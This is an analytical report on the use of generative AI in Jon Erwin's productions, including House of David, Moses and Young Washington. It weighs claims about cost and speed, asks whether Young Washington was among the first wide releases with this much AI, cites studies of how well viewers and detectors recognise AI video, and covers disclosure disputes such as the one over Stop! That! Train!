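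Counts of the AI shots in that season range from 70 to 73. Chattaway, in *Newsbites*, quotes Erwin giving the figure of 73 at a television conference in February 2026. The season had 850 effects shots in total, according to UBC Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, which cites a video of Erwin. So about eleven of every twelve effects shots used conventional VFX.

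The second season, which premiered in October 2025, had 350 to 400 AI shots. Many showed battles, with crowds of thousands that the production could not have afforded to film. In TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*, Erwin compared the method to puppetry, with a real actor and a real camera as the hand and the digital world around them as the puppet. The performance and camera movement come from the set, and AI supplies much of what surrounds them.

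Erwin's team combined image generators, video generators and upscalers, and by the end relied on 10 to 15 tools. According to mxdwn, the team was already using Magnific in the first season, along with Runway, Midjourney and Kling. This is further evidence that Erwin used Magnific's upscaler, not its newer design platform, on *Young Washington*.

### What the series cost

Erwin told *Wired*, in remarks also carried by TheWrap, that the AI shots in the second season of *House of David* had a "minuscule" cost compared with conventional VFX. He gave no figures, and he later declined to tell the Miami Herald the budget of either that series or *Moses*.

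Jeff Thomas, an AI filmmaker who directed two episodes of the second season, told the Herald that each episode cost less than $5 million, whereas studios had assumed the show would need $12 million to $15 million. Thomas was in a good position to know, but he also makes his living from AI filmmaking.

Even if his figures are right, AI may explain only part of the difference. The higher amount was what studios expected an epic on the scale of *Game of Thrones* to cost, not a quote for making *House of David* without AI. Salaries, locations and the length of the shoot also affect a budget.

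Erwin said at the February conference that the whole first season cost less than a single episode of some larger streaming shows. This may be true, since the most expensive series have reportedly cost more than $50 million an episode. But only 73 shots in that season used AI, so most of the savings must have come from something other than AI.

The Herald reported 44 million viewers for the series' first season. Amazon had initially ordered only one season but quickly renewed the series.

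### Innovative Dreams

On April 16, 2026, Wonder Project and Luma AI launched Innovative Dreams with backing from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Erwin founded Innovative Dreams and runs it as a standalone business within Wonder Project's studio division, according to Luma's announcement.

Innovative Dreams sells production services, post-production and visual effects to Wonder Project and other studios. It has a research lab and a virtual production stage in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. In virtual production, actors perform on a stage while the crew displays digital backgrounds or combines them with the picture. The company also plans to rent out its facilities and train filmmakers. Broadcast (2026) reported that AWS promoted the launch at NAB, a large trade show for broadcasters.

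The company calls its method "Realtime Hybrid Filmmaking". "Hybrid" refers to the mixture of live actors and generated imagery, and "realtime" means much of the effects work happens during the shoot. The method combines virtual production, visual effects and performance capture, which records an actor's movements as data that can animate a digital figure. Generative AI speeds up each stage, from concept art to post-production.

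Hybrid filmmaking is a large part of Wonder Project's business strategy. Chief executive Kelly Merryman Hoogstraten called the investment "a deliberate bet on Hollywood". The day before *Young Washington* opened, she discussed the company's hybrid filmmaking plans again in an interview with Manfredi (2026), *Inside Wonder Project’s Plan to Super Serve the ‘Faith and Values’ Audience*.

### How the method worked on Moses

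*The Old Stories: Moses* is a three-part companion to *House of David*, with Ben Kingsley as Moses. It was the company's first project to use the full method. Erwin had the idea over Christmas 2025, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon approved the series that month. According to TheWrap, Erwin told a conference audience that his team had prepared the series in three weeks and shot it in one. The team filmed in March on Amazon's studio lot in Culver City, and the series premiered in May.

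The actors performed in front of an LED wall, a very large screen that displays the setting behind them. *How LUMA’s sweet dreams were made from this*, in shots, similarly describes human performers on a physical stage with AI-generated environments around them. An LED wall lets actors see where their characters are supposed to be, and its light falls on their faces and costumes. With a green screen, actors have to imagine the setting, and artists have to match the light later.

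The *Star Wars* series *The Mandalorian* had already used such a wall by 2019, but its artists spent months building the digital settings before the shoot. Erwin said AI cut the time needed to create such material for *Moses* from ten weeks to three or four days. The crew could then make smaller changes almost immediately, such as altering the time of day or adding people in the background.

For the parting of the Red Sea, Erwin's team wrote prompts for video models from Luma and the Chinese company Kling AI, tried 18 versions of the sea, and discarded those that failed. According to the Herald, generating the water took less than an hour, compared with weeks by conventional methods. The crew then put a tidal wave on the wall, and Kingsley reacted to it.

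Other scenes needed more work after filming. For a palace hallway, the crew stacked cardboard boxes as columns, and AI covered them with carvings. There was room for only 20 extras, so AI added hundreds more. Editors and AI artists received footage within minutes and showed nearly finished sequences to the actors and director while everyone was still on the stage. If a wall looked wrong or an actor was facing the wrong way, Erwin could presumably reshoot at once. In ordinary post-production, he might have found the problem months later, after the actors had left.

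TheWrap also mentions motion-captured actors whom AI rendered in nearly real time, but it does not say which characters they played. Motion capture might have been useful for the crowds, or for action too dangerous or expensive to film.

Erwin said that Kingsley's performance was off limits to AI because facial expressions are so intricate. "That's always real," he said. Yet the Herald reported that he used AI to make Kingsley look younger. He may mean that AI changed the skin but kept the timing and expression of the performance, though the audience still saw a face that AI had altered. His firmer rule is that he will not use AI to replace an actor.

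The whole project took less than five months from idea to release, which is very fast for a three-part historical drama. The shoot took an impressive one week, but the project also included the script, the AI trailer, the preparation and roughly two months between the shoot and the premiere. The April launch announcement and the May premiere are public, so Erwin's timeline is easier to check than his claims about cost.

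Accounts of the workforce are less consistent. The Herald says *Moses* had a crew of 100, while TheWrap cites Erwin as saying it employs 600 people in Los Angeles. The higher number might include everyone who worked on the series before and after the shoot. But in February, before he shot *Moses*, Erwin said that *House of David* employed 600 people, so he or TheWrap may have confused the two productions.

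### How Young Washington differed

Erwin shot *Young Washington* more traditionally. Filming in Ireland began more than seven months before Innovative Dreams launched, and the AI work mostly came afterwards. The film's methods were therefore closer to those of *House of David* than to those of *Moses*, even though *Moses* reached audiences first.

The table compares the four productions. The hourly figures assume that each season of *House of David* has eight episodes of about 50 minutes.

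| Production | First shown | Where the actors performed | AI shots | AI shots per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *House of David*, season 1 | Early 2025 | Greece, with some green-screen work | 70–73 | About 11 |
| *House of David*, season 2 | October 2025 | Greece and LED stages | 350–400 | About 50–60 |
| *The Old Stories: Moses* | May 2026 | A stage in Culver City | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Young Washington* | June 2026 | Ireland | About 100 | About 54 |

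By this measure, the film used AI about five times as heavily as the first season of *House of David* and about as heavily as the second. The second season had 400 AI shots to the film's 100 because a season of television is much longer than a film. The comparison is rough, since one shot may contain far more AI imagery than another.

The second season of *House of David* premiered while *Young Washington* was in production, and Erwin shot the miniseries *Moses* while the film was in post-production, so he could have carried techniques and people from one project to the next. But he could not have used the *Moses* method for the film's main shoot in Ireland, which began before he had the idea for the miniseries.

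### Erwin's commercial interest

Erwin heads a company that sells the methods he praises, so his estimates of savings also help promote its business. They may still be accurate, and few directors have as much experience with these tools.

The broadest claim is that AI can make productions "three to five times faster, at less than 30% the cost". Thomas's figures for *House of David* imply a somewhat smaller saving unless the episodes cost much less than $5 million, which is 42% of $12 million and 33% of $15 million. When the Herald asked Erwin about the extras whom AI had displaced on *Moses*, he replied that the series would never have been made without AI, and that what it would have cost otherwise was the wrong question. If so, the saving can't be measured against a conventional *Moses*, because there would not have been one.

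Other companies agree that the method is cheaper, but they have similar interests. Vu Technologies (2025), which supplied two LED walls for the second season of *House of David*, quoted its own chief executive and Runway's saying that such results were possible at "a fraction of the cost". Amazon also sells AI services, and its AI studio cites the same season's battles as an example of what AI can do, according to Interaksyon's *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026).

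Amazon's decisions are better evidence than its publicity that AI saved money. It presumably saw the budgets, then ordered more *House of David* and approved *Moses* within weeks of Erwin's idea. It would have been less likely to do so if the savings were not real. However, Amazon might have renewed a series with 44 million viewers at almost any reasonable price, so these decisions do not show how much AI saved.

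At the launch of Innovative Dreams, Erwin said he believed its workflow was the industry's first of its kind to produce finished images at scale. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, an executive at the Indian media company JioStar, told a conference panel that his company had released a full season of an entirely AI-generated show in 2025. That show had no live actors to combine with AI, so it is a different kind of production, but it weakens any broader claim that *Moses* was the first large AI series. The Herald more cautiously calls Erwin "among the first" directors at a major streaming service to fully integrate AI.

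### Later work and the sequel

Wonder Project and Amazon began filming the third and final season of *House of David* in September 2026. They returned to Greece, according to The Futon Critic's *Wonder Project and Amazon MGM Studios Begin Production on Season Three* (2026), although Erwin had shot *Moses* without leaving Los Angeles. The announcement did not mention AI. Erwin probably still plans to use it, because he said in February that the series would be a "time capsule" of how the technology developed from season to season. The return to Greece suggests that even Wonder Project does not see the stage as a full replacement for location filming.

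The film has become one of Erwin's credentials as an AI filmmaker. Vogel (2026), in *The Future of Filmmaking With AI*, announced him for a September 30 industry panel on combining live action with AI and introduced him as the filmmaker behind *Young Washington*.

He announced the sequel, *1776*, on July 5, two days after the film opened. He had just begun writing it and promised, in a video quoted by WAPE's *In brief* (2026), that it would be "epic in every way". He did not say in the quoted remarks whether he would use AI, but it would be surprising if he didn't, given his record and the events of 1776. A British fleet of hundreds of ships arrived at New York that summer, and in December Washington led his army across the Delaware, another icy river.

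## Was it one of the first widely released films with this much AI?

Piwoński made this claim on the day the film opened, and he hedged it. *Young Washington*, he wrote, "may turn out to be" one of the first widely distributed films in which AI played so large a role in post-production. Near the end of his article he repeated the claim with an odd condition: the film would be one of the first if it earned about $20 million in its opening weekend, as forecasters expected. Ticket sales have no bearing on how much AI a film contains or on who used it first. He may have meant that it would be one of the first box-office successes made with so much AI, which is a different claim. (It took $19.4 million that weekend, so it roughly met his condition.)

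The claim is hard to check because its terms are vague, and it is clearly false on some readings and probably true on others. "AI" covers both face-replacement software and video generators. "Widely released" could refer to the number of cinemas or the size of the audience, and a streaming series can reach more people than a film in 2,700 cinemas. "So large a role" could refer to the number of shots, the minutes on screen or the area of the picture.

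### What counts as AI

Effects companies used AI in major films for years before *Young Washington*. Most of it was what film writers call machine learning, software that learns one narrow job from examples. Generative AI is also a branch of machine learning, but it can do many jobs.

Some of the older tools don't create pictures. For *The Irishman* (2019), the effects company Industrial Light & Magic used computer graphics to make Robert De Niro and his co-stars look younger. A program then searched hundreds of older films for frames with similar angles and lighting for the artists to compare with their work. For *Dune: Part Two* (2024), the company DNEG trained a model to outline the actors' eyes so that artists could tint them blue.

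Film Stories lists both films among productions that used AI. If using AI to find eyes counts, Piwoński's claim is wrong. DNEG trained its model on hundreds of blue-eye shots from the first *Dune*, and the sequel probably had hundreds more. The sequel also opened two years before *Young Washington* and in more cinemas.

*Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* (2021) went further. Stunt performers did much of the fighting, and the Australian company Rising Sun Pictures used machine learning to replace their faces with the actors'. It collected 30,000 face images of five characters and trained five main models. Each model learned what an actor's face looks like from many angles and in different light. It could then take a frame of a stunt performer mid-kick and produce the actor's face in the same position.

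A model like this is generative AI by a literal definition, because it makes new picture content. No camera ever recorded that face on that body. But it can make only the face it learned, whereas a general-purpose video generator can attempt a river, a red coat or a hillside in Virginia from a written instruction and some footage. The *Shang-Chi* models also did a job that effects artists already did by other means, and the rest of the frame still came from the camera.

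*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022), which won seven Academy Awards, often comes up as an early AI film. Fortune (2023) credited it with ushering in the use of AI for better and cheaper effects, then turned immediately to diffusion models, which it mistakenly called a type of large language model, the technology behind chatbots. A diffusion model probably didn't make any of the film's images, though the article could easily give that impression. The film opened in March 2022, five months before the public release of Stable Diffusion, which let people generate images on ordinary computers. One of the film's artists has described using a Runway tool that saves a lot of tedious work by cutting objects out of their backgrounds, but doesn't generate new images.

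The AI that caused controversy in *The Brutalist* (2024) changed the film's sound. The filmmakers used Respeecher's software to correct certain vowels and letters in Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian lines. The director, Brady Corbet, said they changed no English dialogue. The edits may matter a great deal to someone judging Brody's performance, but they don't add to a count of AI-augmented shots.

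The case that *Young Washington* was early is strongest if "AI" means general-purpose generators that make scenery, clothing and other picture content. Film Stories found this kind of AI "markedly uncommon" in high-profile films, with only one or two instances, whereas machine-learning face replacement and de-aging had become increasingly common.

### What counts as a wide release

American box-office trackers commonly call a release wide when a film plays in at least 600 cinemas. *Young Washington* easily passed that threshold, which excludes several productions that used generative AI earlier or much more heavily.

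One is *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series that Netflix released in April 2025. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that its creators had used AI tools to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Engadget's *Netflix is already using generative AI in its original shows* describes this as a single effects shot, but TVBEurope quotes Sarandos calling it both "a shot" and a "VFX sequence", so there may have been a few. Either way, the amount was tiny, and Erwin's *House of David* had brought more than 70 AI shots to Amazon's streaming service about two months earlier.

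Streaming series don't count as wide releases, but they can reach more people than a film in cinemas. *Young Washington* earned about $47 million in cinemas, or roughly four million tickets at ordinary American prices, while the first season of *House of David* reportedly had 44 million viewers. Erwin's series therefore has a stronger claim than his film to being the first to bring AI imagery to a mass audience.

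*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy, has far more AI in it than *Young Washington*. The AI company Higgsfield generated the entire film. Screen Daily reported that the first 25 minutes contain 253 finished shots. At that rate, the whole film would have about 960, nearly ten times the number of AI shots in *Young Washington*. Higgsfield showed it in Cannes in May 2026, six weeks before *Young Washington* opened.

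Accounts of that showing differ. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* objected to headlines that placed the premiere at the Cannes Film Festival, and compared the claim to a band hiring the back room of a pub in Glastonbury and saying it had played "at Glastonbury". Patton (2026), in *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free*, wrote that the company released the film at the Marché du Film, the trade market that runs alongside the festival. Both accounts can be correct if the showing was part of the market's wider programme, where companies can present films that the festival has not selected. Neither account describes a wide release, and Love Horror's *‘Hell Grind’ Unveils First Fully AI-Generated Fantasy Trailer* noted that the film had no release date.

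*Watch the Skies* comes closer. It is a Swedish science fiction film from 2022 that reached American cinemas in 2025. For that release, the original cast recorded their lines in English, and the company Flawless used AI to change their mouth movements to match. This probably affected most shots in which someone speaks on camera, so several hundred shots is a reasonable guess. It very likely has more shots with an AI-altered picture than *Young Washington*, but it played in far fewer cinemas, and the AI changed only the actors' mouths.

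The claim is safer if it covers only the United States. Bugaj, the JioStar executive whose company made a fully AI-generated season of *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, told TheWrap's panel that China already had a $20 billion industry in AI-generated animation. He works in the field and was promoting it, so the figure may be too high. But with so much production in China and India, an earlier wide release there is quite possible, and American entertainment sites could easily have missed it.

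### Earlier and contemporary cases

The table includes these productions and a few others. Most of the film entries come from Film Stories, which relied on effects companies' websites, interviews and filmmakers' statements.

| Production | Year | Release | Kind of AI | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shang-Chi* | 2021 | Wide | Face replacement | Six sequences |
| *Everything Everywhere All at Once* | 2022 | Limited, then wide | Effects tools, probably not generative | No count |
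| *Dune: Part Two* | 2024 | Wide | Finding eyes for artists to tint | No count |
| *Late Night with the Devil* | 2024 | Wide | Generated still images | 3 images |
| *Here* | 2024 | Wide | De-aging and ageing of faces | Lead actors at several ages |
| *The Brutalist* | 2024 | Limited, then wide | Voice alteration | Some Hungarian dialogue |
| *A Complete Unknown* | 2024 | Wide | Face replacement | 3 shots |
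| *El Eternauta* | 2025 | Streaming series | Generated effects | One shot or short sequence |
| *Watch the Skies* (English version) | 2025 | Limited | Altered mouth movements | No count |
| *Happy Gilmore 2* | 2025 | Streaming film | De-aging | One flashback |
| *Hell Grind* | 2026 | Cannes showing only | Fully generated video | All 95 minutes |
| *Young Washington* | 2026 | Wide | Generated scenery, clothing and effects | About 100 shots |

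Neowin reported the use of AI in *Happy Gilmore 2*, based on Netflix's account of its own work.

*Late Night with the Devil*, a low-budget horror film set during a 1970s talk show, is the clearest forerunner in the table. It opened in about 1,000 American cinemas in March 2024. Its directors, Cameron and Colin Cairnes, admitted experimenting with AI for three still images, which they edited further and showed very briefly between scenes. *Young Washington* was therefore not the first wide release to contain AI-generated images. But the earlier film used far less AI, since its three stills would fill only a few seconds of screen time.

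Film Stories lists no other film using AI that had already been widely released in cinemas in 2025 or 2026. *Killing Satoshi*, which uses AI for all of its backgrounds, could easily exceed the roughly 100 AI shots in *Young Washington*, but *Doug Liman Says AI Helped Slash ‘Killing Satoshi’ Budget* (Ruimy, 2026) reports that it was still in production in April 2026.

The strongest rival to *Young Washington* is *Here*, Robert Zemeckis's drama about the people who live in one house over many years. It opened in more than 2,000 American cinemas in November 2024. Tom Hanks and Robin Wright play their characters from youth to old age. A company called Metaphysic trained its software on pictures of the actors when they were younger, then used it to change their faces through a large part of the story. If face replacement counts as generative AI, *Here* probably ranks ahead of *Young Washington*,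 both in date and in how much the film depended on the technology.

### How large a share of *Young Washington* was AI?

No one has published the film's total number of shots, but it can be estimated. The film runs about 120 minutes, or 7,200 seconds (some listings give 111 minutes). Suppose the average shot lasts three to five seconds, which is typical of a modern American film with a fair amount of action.

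- At three seconds a shot, the film has 2,400 shots, and 100 of them are 4.2%.
- At five seconds a shot, it has 1,440 shots, and 100 of them are 6.9%.

So AI probably made or changed part of the picture in about 4% to 7% of the shots. The shorter running time would raise the upper figure to 7.5%, and a longer average shot length of six seconds would raise it to a little over 8%.

This is a share of shots, and the share of screen time could be quite different. If the AI shots are mostly two-second glimpses of a battle, they fill 200 seconds, or 2.8% of the film. If they are mostly eight-second views of rivers and forests, they fill 800 seconds, or 11.1%.

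The share of picture area is lower still, because AI usually supplied only part of the frame. If it covered a third of the frame on average, AI imagery would make up 0.9% of the picture area shown during the film with two-second shots, and 3.7% with eight-second shots. The same 100 shots could therefore account for anywhere from about 1% to 11% of the film, depending on the measure and on facts that Erwin has not published.

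Which of two films used more AI can depend on the measure. In *Here*, the camera looks across a living room from one position for nearly the whole film, and there are so few ordinary cuts that a count of shots would mean very little. If, for illustration, AI-altered faces were on screen for half an hour and covered 2% of the frame, *Here* would have 1,800 seconds of AI screen time, but only as much AI picture area as 36 seconds of fully generated video. If the about 100 AI shots in *Young Washington* lasted four seconds on average and AI filled a third of the frame, that film would have much less AI screen time, at 400 seconds, but much more AI picture area, equivalent to 133 seconds of fully generated video.

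By any of these estimates, the great majority of *Young Washington* contains no generative AI. The amount is large only compared with what other filmmakers have disclosed, so the phrase "this much AI" could mislead ordinary viewers into thinking that AI made most of the film.

### Undisclosed use

A firm ranking would require every studio to say how much AI it used, and most have not. Film Stories says its list probably covers only a small share of the films that used AI, because some entries rest only on a short comment on an effects company's website. Rising Sun says filmmakers also used its face-replacement software on *The Flash* and *Elvis*, but Film Stories could not establish which scenes. It left out *Deadpool & Wolverine* and *Sonic the Hedgehog 3*, which had used AI in some way, because it could not find out how.

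Filmmakers have good reasons to keep quiet about using AI. *The Brutalist* and *Emilia Pérez* both used it on actors' voices, and the resulting arguments may have hurt their chances at the Oscars. In 2026 the animator Jorge R. Gutierrez joined Amazon's fund for AI productions and left two days later after a wave of criticism, TheWrap reported. Erwin is unusual because his business benefits when people know about his AI shots. Until disclosure rules require more of other filmmakers, the public record will overrepresent films like his.

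The gap could be big enough to change the answer. A large superhero film may have more than 2,000 effects shots. If its effects companies used generative AI in one out of twenty, perhaps to extend a street or fill in a patch of sky, it would match Erwin's total, and people outside the production might not notice. This is plausible for a film from 2025 or early 2026, since TheWrap described studios as "quietly integrating AI tools into their workflows" by June 2026. It is much less likely for a film from 2022 or 2023, when video generators could not yet produce stable, detailed pictures for a cinema screen.

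New disclosures about earlier films can also only add to the number that came before *Young Washington*, so "one of the first" is a much better description than "the first". Even if two or three blockbusters turn out to have used as much generative AI a few months earlier, Erwin's film would still be an early case.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Piwoński's. *Young Washington* is the earliest known wide release in American cinemas whose director has publicly said that general-purpose generative AI made or changed part of the image in about 100 finished shots.

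## Could viewers tell, and did it matter to them?

Several people suspected that *Young Washington* contained generative AI before Erwin confirmed it. The production has never said which shots used it, so they may have been wrong about particular ones. Some people rejected the film as soon as they heard about the AI, but those who bought tickets mostly liked what they saw.

### What people said they saw

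Burns, the historian who first raised the subject, was judging from short clips on Facebook. Besides the left-handed musket and the percussion cap, Tan lists a soldier whose look "can't decide if it is 1050 or 1750".

The costume, like the weapons, could have been an ordinary human mistake. The lighting and movement Burns also mentioned are more direct evidence of AI, but they are harder to judge on Facebook, where heavy compression smears fine detail and can make real movement look odd.

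Kojder, who reviewed the film for the website Flickering Myth on June 25, was much more certain. He complained of "unmistakable, hideous generative AI throughout" and singled out the war sequences. "Throughout" is a strong word, since about 100 shots are probably 4% to 7% of the film. The shots may be scattered from beginning to end, or he may have counted some conventional VFX as AI. He may also have learned about the AI from the credits, since a picture of them had been on X for two days. In a passage that Tan quotes, Kojder says he raises the point about every film in which he finds out about AI or notices it himself, but he doesn't say which happened here.

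Brian Orndorf was more careful in his review for Blu-ray.com. He said "iffy CGI (which looks like AI at times)" hindered the battle scenes. CGI, or computer-generated imagery, usually means images artists make with 3D software. Orndorf described how the effects looked without claiming to know how they were made.

The viewer who photographed the credits was right that the film used AI. But credits list people and jobs rather than shots, so some of the moments he noticed may not have been made with AI.

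Other complaints seem to have had little to do with how the film looked. Under an Instagram post about the AMC preview programme, one person objected that the film credited people as "ai artists" and added "no thank you". Another wrote "Too bad it was made with AI." Someone who hadn't seen any of the film could have written either comment.

The best evidence that AI could pass unnoticed is a favourable review on RogerEbert.com, *Young Washington George Washington American History Movie Review*, in which Seitz (2026) never mentions AI. He singles out the river crossing, where AI supplied most of the river, and says "you can feel the cold water seeping into your shoes". He also praises the film's panoramas of mountains, fields and water, some of which AI may have extended.

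He could have noticed the AI and decided not to mention it, but then he would have been unlikely to choose the river scene as his example of a convincing one. The scene was probably more convincing because the actors, the raft and the water around them were real.

### Erwin's reply and the missing list

According to D'Silva, Erwin responded to the complaints by saying that some viewers had confused AI with conventional VFX. Erwin was in a better position to know than the people complaining, but he also had a commercial interest in defending the tools. D'Silva gives no example of a shot that viewers had misjudged.

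Erwin and his accusers could both be right. Suppose viewers complained about ten shots and AI had contributed to six of them. The viewers would have noticed AI in those six and, as Erwin says, mistaken other effects for it in the other four.

To find out, someone would need to compare the images people complained about with a list of the AI-augmented shots and what AI did in each one. A soldier holding the wrong musket might be a real extra with a real prop, standing in front of a hillside that AI had extended. That shot would count towards Erwin's 100, but the musket would be the props department's mistake.

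### How well people recognise AI video

Experiments give some idea of how often viewers are likely to be right about whether footage is AI-generated. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested the footage closest to the kind in *Young Washington*. They recruited 87 people with no professional experience in AI, computer graphics or video production. Each watched 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds, half of them real, and decided whether each clip was real or AI-generated. Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked.

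The researchers made the AI clips in three ways. They generated some from a written description alone and others by animating a still picture. For the rest, they used outpainting, in which AI extends real footage beyond the edges of its frame. Outpainting is very similar to the set extension that Erwin's artists used, and both combine camera footage with AI imagery.

Participants were right 60% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 79% of the animated stills but only 43% of the clips made from text. For outpainting the figure was 49%, no better than guessing.

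Outpainting was hardest to spot in historical scenes, where people recognised it only 32% of the time, compared with 61% in natural environments. The historical figure comes from just two clips, so one very convincing clip would be enough to produce it. Either figure could apply to *Young Washington*, a film about the 1750s in which many shots show soldiers in a wilderness.

The results for real clips are just as relevant to Erwin's reply. Participants correctly identified 64% of the real clips but only 48% of the real nature footage, mistaking more than half of it for AI. Viewers could easily have suspected that an unaltered shot of an Irish valley was AI too.

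In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, participants said "AI" for about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones. That averages about 46% of all clips, slightly less than the true share of 50%, so the totals give little support to the paper's conclusion that people had a general bias towards assuming videos were AI-generated. The bias appears in the nature footage but not overall.

Two 2026 studies with larger collections of clips and newer generators found similar results. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 student volunteers on silent five-second clips of one person speaking. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used clips of crisis events and had three reviewers judge each one. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers did not count as correct.

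| Kind of clip | Size of the test | AI clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, history and nature scenes | 87 people, 36 clips each | About 57% | 64% |
| One person speaking | Estimated 118 people | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Crisis events | 53,550 judgments | 60.3% | 71.9% |

In all three tests, people missed at least a third of the AI clips and mistook a fair number of real ones for AI. In the crisis study, reviewers called 22.8% of the real videos AI-generated. About nine in ten videos in that study were AI-generated, which may have made reviewers more suspicious than a cinema audience would be.

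A partly generated shot is not necessarily harder to recognise than a fully generated one, even though more of it is real. The volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' study also judged two collections made up largely of altered or animated faces. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of those fakes, and found them much easier to recognise than the fully generated clips. But people look closely at faces, and most of the AI in *Young Washington* seems to have been in the surroundings, so this result may not apply to the film.

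### Applying the results to a film

Even fairly good judges would wrongly flag many shots as AI in a film like this, because AI changed so few shots. Suppose *Young Washington* has 1,800 shots, averaging four seconds each, and a viewer judges them as accurately as the participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study judged outpainting and real footage. The viewer would correctly identify 49 of the 100 AI shots but, at an error rate of 36%, would also mistake 612 of the other 1,700 for AI. Only about 7% of the flagged shots would be AI shots.

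Real viewers surely flag fewer shots than that, since nobody suspects AI in an ordinary conversation by a fireplace. But for most of their suspicions to be right, a viewer who correctly flagged 49 AI shots could wrongly flag no more than 48 of the 1,700 other shots, an error rate of less than 3%.

Erwin's claim that people mistook other effects for AI is very likely true of at least some shots. The calculation doesn't refute the broader complaint that the film contains AI, because a viewer who correctly suspects even one shot is right about that.

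The three experiments compared AI with real footage, so they didn't test the exact confusion Erwin described. A battle scene may also contain conventional VFX. An effects artist's digital explosion can look fake in much the same way as an AI-generated one, and viewers would probably find it harder to tell those two apart than to tell either from a real explosion.

Cinema audiences also watch differently from people who have been asked to spot AI. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the two kinds of viewing. Participants first watched 20 five-second videos to understand their content, then took a break and watched another 20 to look for AI. Someone following Washington's retreat is more like a participant in the first part, and also can't replay a shot that may last only three seconds.

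Other factors make AI easier to spot in a cinema. A big screen makes small errors visible, and an AI-augmented shot usually sits between two shots straight from the camera, so a change in sharpness or light may stand out. On balance, most viewers probably missed most of the extended backgrounds, though this is a guess based on clips quite unlike a finished film.

Software would not have settled the argument. Shykula and colleagues tested nine programs that detect fake video. Depending on the program, an AI clip scored higher for fakeness than a real one 44.0% to 69.7% of the time, where 50% is chance. The programs had been trained on older face-swapping videos, so they would be even less suited to a shot of a frozen river.

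### Suspicion without proof: *Stop! That! Train!*

A dispute over another American film released that summer shows how people argue about AI when they can't check whether it was used. *Stop! That! Train!*, a disaster-film spoof starring the drag performer RuPaul, premiered in New York on May 28, 2026, and opened on June 12. Accusations about AI began soon after the premiere.

The accusations that *Stop! That! Train!* used AI came mainly from Gloria Cook, a freelance VFX artist, who wrote on the film-review site Letterboxd that it was one of the most conspicuous uses of AI she had seen. Her evidence, according to the A.V. Club's *Stop! That! Train! director says Stop! Those! AI! Accusations!*, was that the train's windows changed in size and number in the trailer. That would be odd for a 3D model but is typical of drift in generated video.

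Cook also looked at the credits, which gave a company called Acme AI top billing for the effects. IMDb listed 26 compositors but no 3D artists. She wrote of her conclusion, "I can't say for sure."

Each of her clues had an innocent explanation. IMDb's crew lists are often incomplete. The A.V. Club pointed out that the film's deliberately fake-looking CGI might simply resemble AI. TheWrap's *‘Stop! That! Train!’ Director Adam Shankman Denies Use of Generative AI* (2026) suggested that Acme AI might have worked only on rough planning images or something similar.

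In Xtra's interview *‘Stop! That! Train!’ director Adam Shankman says the movie used AI*, Shankman said that one or two shots of the train were AI and that the view out of the windows was "mostly AI". His later response on Instagram, in early June, sounded like a complete denial. He said that human hands had made every shot and that the film had "ZERO shots conceived by AI".

After the interview appeared, the distributor, Bleecker Street, gave a third account, saying the effects team had used AI tools in three moments. In one shot, the tools adjusted the angle of filmed scenery outside the windows, and in "2 frames" they helped fit a CGI train into live-action footage. Two frames last a twelfth of a second, so the company presumably meant two shots.

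These accounts are hard to reconcile, because scenery that is "mostly AI" sounds like much more than one adjusted shot. Shankman may have been speaking loosely in the interview, or the distributor may have been counting narrowly. Nobody outside the production can tell which without the effects files.

The word "conceived" then got a lot of attention. An opinion piece in Xtra generously read it to mean that Shankman had never asked AI to come up with a shot. In that sense, the denial could be literally true of a film that used plenty of AI. The piece compared the denial with the response to *What Jennifer Did*, a 2024 Netflix documentary whose director denied using AI to alter images but acknowledged using "various tools".

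In a follow-up article, The A.V. Club treated Shankman's admission as confirming what his critics had said. It confirmed their main accusation, but it did not show that AI had caused the changing windows in the trailer, because neither he nor Bleecker Street said which shots of the train had used it. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026), an article from Duke University, still reported only the denial on June 29, almost three weeks after the interview.

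Erwin was more open about his film, but even that had a drawback. People who know that a film contains about 100 AI shots, but not which ones, can reasonably suspect any image that looks wrong.

Viewers can also mistake human work for AI. According to the Xtra opinion piece, the makers of *The Devil Wears Prada 2* needed an image that looked like an AI-generated meme and hired an artist to paint it.

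### Reviews and audience scores

Critics were divided. On Rotten Tomatoes, which reports the share of reviews that are positive, the film scored 61% on opening day and 59% by July 22. The later score is based on only 59 reviews, so a single review can move it by almost two points, and the drop means very little. The average rating there was 6.1 out of 10. On Metacritic, which averages critics' scores and gives some publications more weight, the film scored 49 out of 100 from 13 reviews.

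Critics who disliked the film had many complaints besides AI. Kojder called it a tedious history lesson with a stiff leading man, and he disliked its constant repetition of a line about pawns and kings. He wrote that the AI "doesn't help anything", which suggests that he would have panned the film even without it. Gottesman stayed to read the AI credits, but his main complaint, which he put in his headline, was that the film is boring. Eileen Jones of *Jacobin* also found it dull.

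In *'Young Washington' Review* for TheWrap, Bibbiani (2026) objected most to the appeal for money over the closing credits, which Kojder and Seitz also mentioned. Angel's fundraising seems to have irritated these reviewers about as much as Erwin's AI did.

The battle scenes, where people most often suspected AI, got some of the film's best reviews. Mick LaSalle of the *San Francisco Chronicle* praised them, and Rotten Tomatoes' summary of the reviews calls them "rousing", but Orndorf found them underwhelming.

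Audiences liked the film more than critics did. CinemaScore, which polls moviegoers on opening night, recorded an average grade of A on a scale from A+ to F. In a PostTrak survey, 81% said they would definitely recommend it.

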